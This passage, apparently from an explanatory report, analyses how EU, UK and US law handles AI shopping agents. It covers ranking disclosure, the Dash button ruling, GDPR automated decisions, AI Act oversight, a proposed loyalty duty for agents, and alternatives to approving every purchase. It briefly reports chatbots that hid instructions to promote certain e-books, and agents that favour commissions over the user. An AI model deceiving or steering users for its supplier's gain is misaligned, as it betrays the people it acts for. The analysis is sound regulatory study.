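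The association represents banks, which would benefit from rules that share the losses with technology companies. Its preference for private rules also conflicts with Wagman's view that industry standards work well for identifying agents and processing payments but badly for liability, because every company involved would rather someone else paid. The card networks did agree on protections that exceeded the legal minimum, but they had a commercial reason to, because people were reluctant to use cards until they knew that a thief couldn't empty their accounts. If people are equally reluctant to let agents spend their money, companies may decide that covering some bad purchases is cheaper than losing customers, as American Express seems to have done.

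## Legal duties of human oversight, disclosure and loyalty

Contract and payment law mostly settles who pays after a bad purchase. Other laws are meant to improve the purchase beforehand by requiring companies to explain a ranking, show a price before an order or let a person supervise an algorithm. Lawmakers wrote many of these rules for websites, loans and public services, so they cover some shopping algorithms much better than others.

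| Duty | Whom it binds | Does it reach shopping algorithms? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a ranking works (EU) | Marketplaces and sites that compare several sellers | Yes |
| Offer a ranking without profiling (EU) | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes, on the largest marketplaces |
| Show the price and label the order button (EU) | Businesses that sell to consumers online | Yes, but unclear when software places the order |
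| Limit fully automated decisions (EU) | Whoever controls the personal data behind the decision | Mainly decisions about a shopper, such as refusing credit |
| Design for human oversight (EU AI Act) | Suppliers and professional users of high-risk systems | Rarely |
| Act loyally for the user (US bill) | Suppliers of agents that use large platforms | Yes, if Congress passes it |

### Explaining a ranking

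Since May 2022, online marketplaces in the EU have had to tell customers which main parameters determine the order of search results, and the relative importance of each. Customers must be able to reach this explanation easily from the results page. A similar duty covers comparison sites, even if the purchase happens elsewhere. Neither rule applies to a shop that sells only its own stock.

The law defines ranking as the relative prominence a business gives to products, whatever technology it uses. So a marketplace chatbot that names three detergents in reply to a search is probably ranking them.

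But the explanation can be general, and a platform doesn't have to publish its algorithm or the exact weights. In the earlier detergent example, the plain detergent came first when the weight on profit was 0.4, and the citrus one came first when it was 0.6. A shop could describe both rankings as based mainly on the customer's preferences and partly on its own earnings. Customers would learn that profit affects rankings, but not whether it had changed the one they were seeing.

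EU sellers must tell customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price, but they don't have to reveal what other people pay.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest companies, to explain in their terms and conditions how their recommender systems work and any options for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's tastes or income. The largest marketplaces, including Amazon, Temu and Zalando, are in this group. Amazon challenged its inclusion, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case in November 2025.

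An option without profiling would have helped shoppers in the headphone experiment who saw more expensive products because they had higher incomes. It does less about a platform's profit motive. Suppose a household likes plain detergent, but the average customer prefers citrus and rates it 8 out of 10, compared with 7 for plain. If the household turns profiling off, the shop can rank by these averages and keep its 0.4 weight on profit:

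- **Plain:** 7 + 0.4 × $1 = 7.4
- **Citrus:** 8 + 0.4 × $3 = 9.2

The plain product ranked first when profiling was on. With profiling off, the household has more privacy but sees a less suitable product at the top, and the ranking gives profit the same weight as before. The household might still prefer this ranking if it distrusts what the platform does with its data.

### The order button and the Dash ruling

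The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires order buttons to say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Just before the customer orders, the seller must also show the product's main characteristics and the total price. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that a button's clarity must be judged by its words alone, without considering the rest of the page. The case concerned a Booking.com button labelled "complete booking" in German.

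Countries apply the rule with slightly different wording. The UK kept its version after leaving the EU. "Buy now" is generally acceptable there, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *German court upholds decision that the Amazon Dash button breaches consumer law* (2019).

#### What the court decided

Amazon's Dash buttons tested how the rule applies to a purchase without a screen. OLG München (2019), a judgment of Munich's higher regional court, describes how they worked in Germany from 2016. Customers used an app to connect the button to their home network and choose a product, and the app showed the price and quantity. After that, pressing the button ordered the product, even if the customer's phone was off.

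A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia sued Amazon and won in March 2018. The higher regional court upheld the decision on 10 January 2019, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Amazon's attempt to appeal in October 2020.

The court's headnotes, OLG München's *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (2019), give three objections:

- The button didn't state that pressing it created an obligation to pay.
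- Customers didn't receive the product details and total price immediately before ordering.
- Amazon's terms were too unclear to be valid. They allowed the price, delivery cost and seller to change between orders, and let Amazon send a substitute if the product was unavailable.

The Associated Press's *Court orders Amazon to end Wi-Fi button purchases in Germany* (2019) reported that Amazon could change the brand, but the substitution clause quoted in the headnotes covers only similar products of the same brand, such as a slightly different pack size.

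Amazon showed customers the price when they set up the button and sent a notification after each order. The lawyers Stadler and Königseder explain that the lower court found neither sufficient, because information from the set-up couldn't carry over to later orders and the notification came too late. Customers could also cancel free of charge in the app for 15 minutes, but Stadler Völkel, an Austrian law firm, notes that pressing the button was still enough to trigger an order.

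Amazon also argued that the button was not part of electronic commerce because it could connect only to the customer's home network. Legal Patent reports that both courts rejected this argument.

#### Whether the rule is too strict

In *Neue digitale Geschäftsmodelle im Handel brauchen einen innovationsfreundlichen Rechtsrahmen* (2018), Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, criticised the first decision, arguing that the law was too inflexible for new ways of selling. The lawyer Becker replied in *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button* (2019) that innovation did not justify changing a price without telling the customer first. Becker argued that someone who pressed the button months after setting it up couldn't be sure of the price. Becker didn't think the right to withdraw solved this, because the customer has to declare the withdrawal, send the goods back on time and may have to pay the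 postage.

Becker's argument works well against changing prices. But a button showing only a brand's logo would have broken the labelling rule even if Amazon had fixed the price for a year. Bitkom's complaint is stronger in that case, because a household reordering the same detergent at the same price would learn little from a label.

#### What the ruling means for automatic orders

Becker expected the same rules to apply to refrigerators and washing machines that place their own orders. These appliances give the household even less control than a Dash button, which someone had to press.

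The result may depend on how the seller arranges the purchase. A household that subscribes to one detergent at a fixed price can see the terms and press a labelled button once for the whole series. A seller's washing machine that reorders at whatever price applies that day looks much more like the Dash button. The hardest case is an independent agent chosen by the household. The shop could argue that showing the price to the agent counts as showing it to the household. If a court required a person to see the price, every automatic purchase would need an approval step.

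A more recent decision from the same Munich court might help sellers. In *Online-Fahrzeugkauf* (2026), a dispute over a car, OLG München found that the button rule does not apply when someone visits an online shop intending to buy. A household that tells its agent to buy detergent clearly intends to buy, but so does a person who presses a Dash button, so it isn't obvious how to reconcile the two decisions.

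### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents or if another law permits it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

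#### The SCHUFA judgment

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

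The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the bank would make the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not count as having made a decision.

In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that handing over a complex formula wasn't enough.

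#### Whether an automatic purchase counts

The table compares an agent that orders detergent with software that refuses to let a shopper pay later.

| Part of Article 22 | Agent orders a $12 detergent | Lender refuses to let the shopper pay later |
|---|---|---|
| Does it use personal data? | Yes, such as past orders | Yes, such as payment history |
| Does software alone decide? | Yes, under a standing instruction | Yes |
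| Is the effect legal or similarly significant? | Arguable: it creates a debt, but a small one that the household asked for | Probably: the GDPR gives refusing online credit as an example |
| Does an exception apply? | Probably, because the household agreed to automatic buying | Possibly, if the lender needs automation for the contract |

A court could reasonably find that Article 22 doesn't apply to ordinary purchases. The detergent order has a legal effect in the literal sense, because the household now owes $12. But the article is mainly meant to protect people from decisions that organisations make about them, and here an agent is acting on the household's behalf.

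Even if the rule on automated decisions applied, it might not make much difference, because the household has probably given explicit consent or has a contract with the supplier for this service. The supplier would have to let the household contest a purchase and reach a person, which would help with a disputed $900 refrigerator, but it wouldn't have to ask for approval beforehand. Sensitive data, such as health information, falls under a stricter rule. An agent that picks detergent because of a child's allergy would probably need explicit consent to use that fact.

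The SCHUFA judgment doesn't turn every recommendation into an automated decision. The bank in that case relied on a score to decide about somebody else. A shopper who taps "approve" after five seconds may rely on an agent just as heavily, but is deciding what to do with their own money. The judgment matters more when a shop relies on another company's fraud score to reject a customer.

The law may become more permissive. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The UK has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can challenge them, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data.

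### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI, but it covers only high-risk systems. Suppliers must design these so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
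- stop the system safely

Having someone monitor the system could satisfy this, if they can step in effectively. A person doesn't generally have to approve each decision. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

An AI system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, policing and access to essential services. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not ordinary shopping. Article 14 could therefore apply to the software a lender uses to decide whether someone can buy headphones in instalments, but not to the agent that chose the headphones. Similarly, the list includes an insurer's software for pricing health insurance, but not an agent that compares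 the policies.

Even with a high-risk system, the Act doesn't make the household responsible for oversight. Its duties for users apply to organisations and professionals, not to people using AI for personal purposes.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

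Two other parts of the Act do apply to shopping assistants. Since August 2026, suppliers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The chatbots in the e-book experiment hid their instructions to promote certain titles, and this greatly changed what people chose, but the unwanted purchase of one cheap book would be hard to describe as significant harm.

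### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require an agent to be loyal to its user, rather than require the user to supervise it. According to the official record, Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, with no other sponsor listed, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

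#### The right to send an agent

The U.S. Senate discussion draft of June 2026 would let people choose an agent to shop and manage accounts for them on large platforms, on the same terms as if they were doing it themselves. It defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Each of these platforms would have to provide an interface for outside agents and give them access equivalent to its own agent's. Amazon could no longer turn away Meta's shopping agent just because Meta is a competitor.

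Under the draft, platforms could still set security standards, limit excessive traffic and charge reasonable fees for heavy use. A platform that blocked an agent for security reasons would have to report this to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and the agent's supplier could appeal.

The bill assumes that agents will use this separate entrance. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, points out that the bill doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to be the user. Some agents already fill in ordinary checkout forms.

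#### Loyalty, care and records

The draft would forbid an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing reasonably foreseeable harm, or going against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. An agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It couldn't use personal data for advertising, or pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific permission. It would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

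Suppose the plain detergent costs $12, the citrus one costs $13, and the agent's supplier earns a 60-cent commission on the citrus one. Choosing citrus for the commission would be disloyal because the household would pay $1 more. The commission itself would not necessarily be illegal. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office suggests that suppliers could earn money from affiliate links as long as they didn't put their own interests first.

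Proving disloyalty would be harder. The supplier could claim that the agent predicted the household would like a citrus scent. The law professor Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, warns that it may be hard to tell an honest mistake about someone's preferences from favouritism. Records can show what an agent bought and which pages it visited, but Goodman doubts that current systems can reliably explain why they acted.

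Users couldn't waive these protections, even by agreeing to a supplier's terms. This would protect people who accept terms without reading them, but it would also prevent anyone from knowingly choosing a free agent funded by selling their data, which a few people might prefer to a monthly fee.

#### Registration and enforcement

Suppliers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces. The draft lets the FTC accept a supplier's own declaration at first. The FTC or an approved certification body would have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent might shop for months before anyone checked it. The draft also counts people who run an agent for themselves as suppliers, so someone using open-source software at home would apparently have to register too.

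When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. A supplier whose update added 20 cents to purchases by 10,000 households could therefore face a fine for 10,000 violations, even if nobody complained.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent's purchase binds the user or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. For example, an agent asked to "book a good hotel in New York" might choose one that costs far more than the user expected. Warner's office says the FTC would develop proposals on fraud, misuse and honest mistakes by agents, but the office's summary mentions only the harm to businesses and the government.

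The bill also doesn't require approval for each purchase. An agent could buy a refrigerator unattended if the user had authorised it to do so and it acted loyally and carefully.

### What regulators can do now

Without a law like Warner's, the FTC relies mainly on its general power against unfair or deceptive practices. It can also enforce a 2010 law on subscriptions and other recurring charges, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The same law could apply to a company that hides a recurring charge behind an agent's approval screen, but it would be much less useful when an agent makes an honest mistake, such as buying the wrong headphones.

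Goodman raises a political problem with giving the FTC more power over agents. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies. An FTC under closer presidential control might not treat every company fairly when deciding which agents to register.

Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. Its 2026 guidance tells businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance clearly covers a shop's sales agent, but it is less clear what a supplier owes when the agent works for the customer and simply makes a poor choice.

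The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design, unfair personalisation and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. Its 2024 review of consumer law estimated that such problems cost people in the EU at least €7.9 billion a year. The Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on the text, so new duties are probably years away.

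### Whether the law should require a human decision

None of these rules generally requires a person to approve what an agent buys. Lawmakers could add such a duty, but research on government algorithms gives them reasons to hesitate.

#### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms seem safer than they are. An agency can then keep using a poor system because a human officially has the final say.

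Companies' own review teams face similar difficulties. Green describes human reviewers as often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

Green proposes making the institution justify the algorithm before using it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review that case. The supplier of a shopping agent would similarly have to test its approval screen. If the agent in the earlier example prepared eight wrong purchases a year and testers caught only two, the supplier couldn't present approval as an effective safeguard.

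The comparison with government has limits. Someone applying for benefits usually can't choose a different algorithm, while a shopper can switch agents or go to a shop. Shoppers also know more about what they want than an official knows about an applicant. Even if a shopper's approval is a weak check, it can catch obvious mistakes, such as an unwanted second pair of headphones in the cart. Green's argument is therefore a better reason to avoid relying on approval than to remove it.

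#### Huq's argument against a general right

Some people might want a human decision as a matter of principle, whether or not it is better. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible reasons for such a right:

- Human decisions might be more accurate.
- People have an interest in taking part and giving their own reasons.
- Machines might fail to treat people as individuals or to reason properly.
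- Widespread use of machines might harm society in other ways.

Huq concludes that none of the arguments he considers supports a general right to a human decision. A human decision can easily be worse than a machine's. Flint, Michigan, for example, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and then found them at a far lower rate. Huq also argues that people already take part in machine decisions by designing the system and choosing its data, so the disagreement is about when they take part. A standing instruction fits this description well, since the household takes part by writing the rules.

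Huq would instead give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects privacy, equality and fair procedure. In the narrow statistical sense, a system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent reports 95% confidence in each of 200 purchases, about ten should turn out to be wrong. If 30 are wrong, the agent is overconfident, and anyone with the results can show this without having reviewed any purchase in advance.

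A shopping agent can be perfectly calibrated and still perform badly, as when it reports 60% confidence and is wrong 40% of the time. Its confidence estimates would still be useful for deciding when to ask the user for help.

Huq discusses only decisions by the state, partly because private uses of algorithms vary so much. Huq also thinks machines shouldn't make morally charged judgements or predict things that nobody can measure properly. The objection about measurement may apply more to choosing a birthday present for a friend than to choosing a detergent, whose quality is fairly easy to measure.

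### Alternatives to approving every purchase

If approval often fails, the law could rely more on testing, audits, loyalty duties or easy reversal. Each works well for some problems but does little about others.

| Problem | Testing before release | Audit | Loyalty duty | Easy reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent favours the top row of a page | Strong | Strong | Weak, since the supplier gains nothing | Weak, since the user won't notice |
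| The supplier earns a commission on a worse product | Weak, unless testers know about it | Strong | Strong, if someone can prove it | Weak |
| The agent orders detergent the household has just bought | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| The agent books a non-refundable flight for the wrong weekend | Moderate | Weak, since the money has gone | Moderate | None |

Testing can reveal biases that no individual user could see, such as the mock-shop agents' tendency to choose products in certain positions. But suppliers would have to repeat the tests after each major model update, because an update can change which products an agent favours.

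Audits can look for conflicts of interest in an agent that is already in use. As with the profit weight in a ranking, an auditor could set the commissions to zero, rerun 1,000 past purchases and count the choices that changed. If the agent switched from citrus to plain detergent in 300 of them, the commissions had clearly affected its choices. The auditor wouldn't necessarily need the agent's reasons, but the supplier would have to save the prices and options the agent originally saw and give the auditor enough access to rerun it.

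Those results matter legally if the supplier owes the user a duty of loyalty, because 300 changed purchases would then be good evidence of a violation. Without that duty, the supplier could disclose its commissions in general terms and continue favouring citrus. The duty adds little where the supplier's interests already match the user's and the agent is simply bad at shopping.

Easy reversal helps with mistakes that only the household can recognise. The agent with eight wrong purchases a year, at $30 each, would cost the user $240 if nobody did anything. Suppose the user recognises six of the mistakes after delivery and can return each one for $5:

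6 × $5 + 2 × $30 = $90

If each return takes 15 minutes, the user spends an hour and a half a year on returns. The careful user in the earlier example lost only $48 but spent three hours and 20 minutes on approvals. Which is better depends on how much the user values their time. Sellers also have to handle the returned goods and may raise their prices to cover the cost.

Lawmakers could also require agents to ask the user before making any non-refundable purchase, a condition that Wagman suggests users put in their own instructions. For this to work, sellers would have to state their refund terms in a standard form that software can read.
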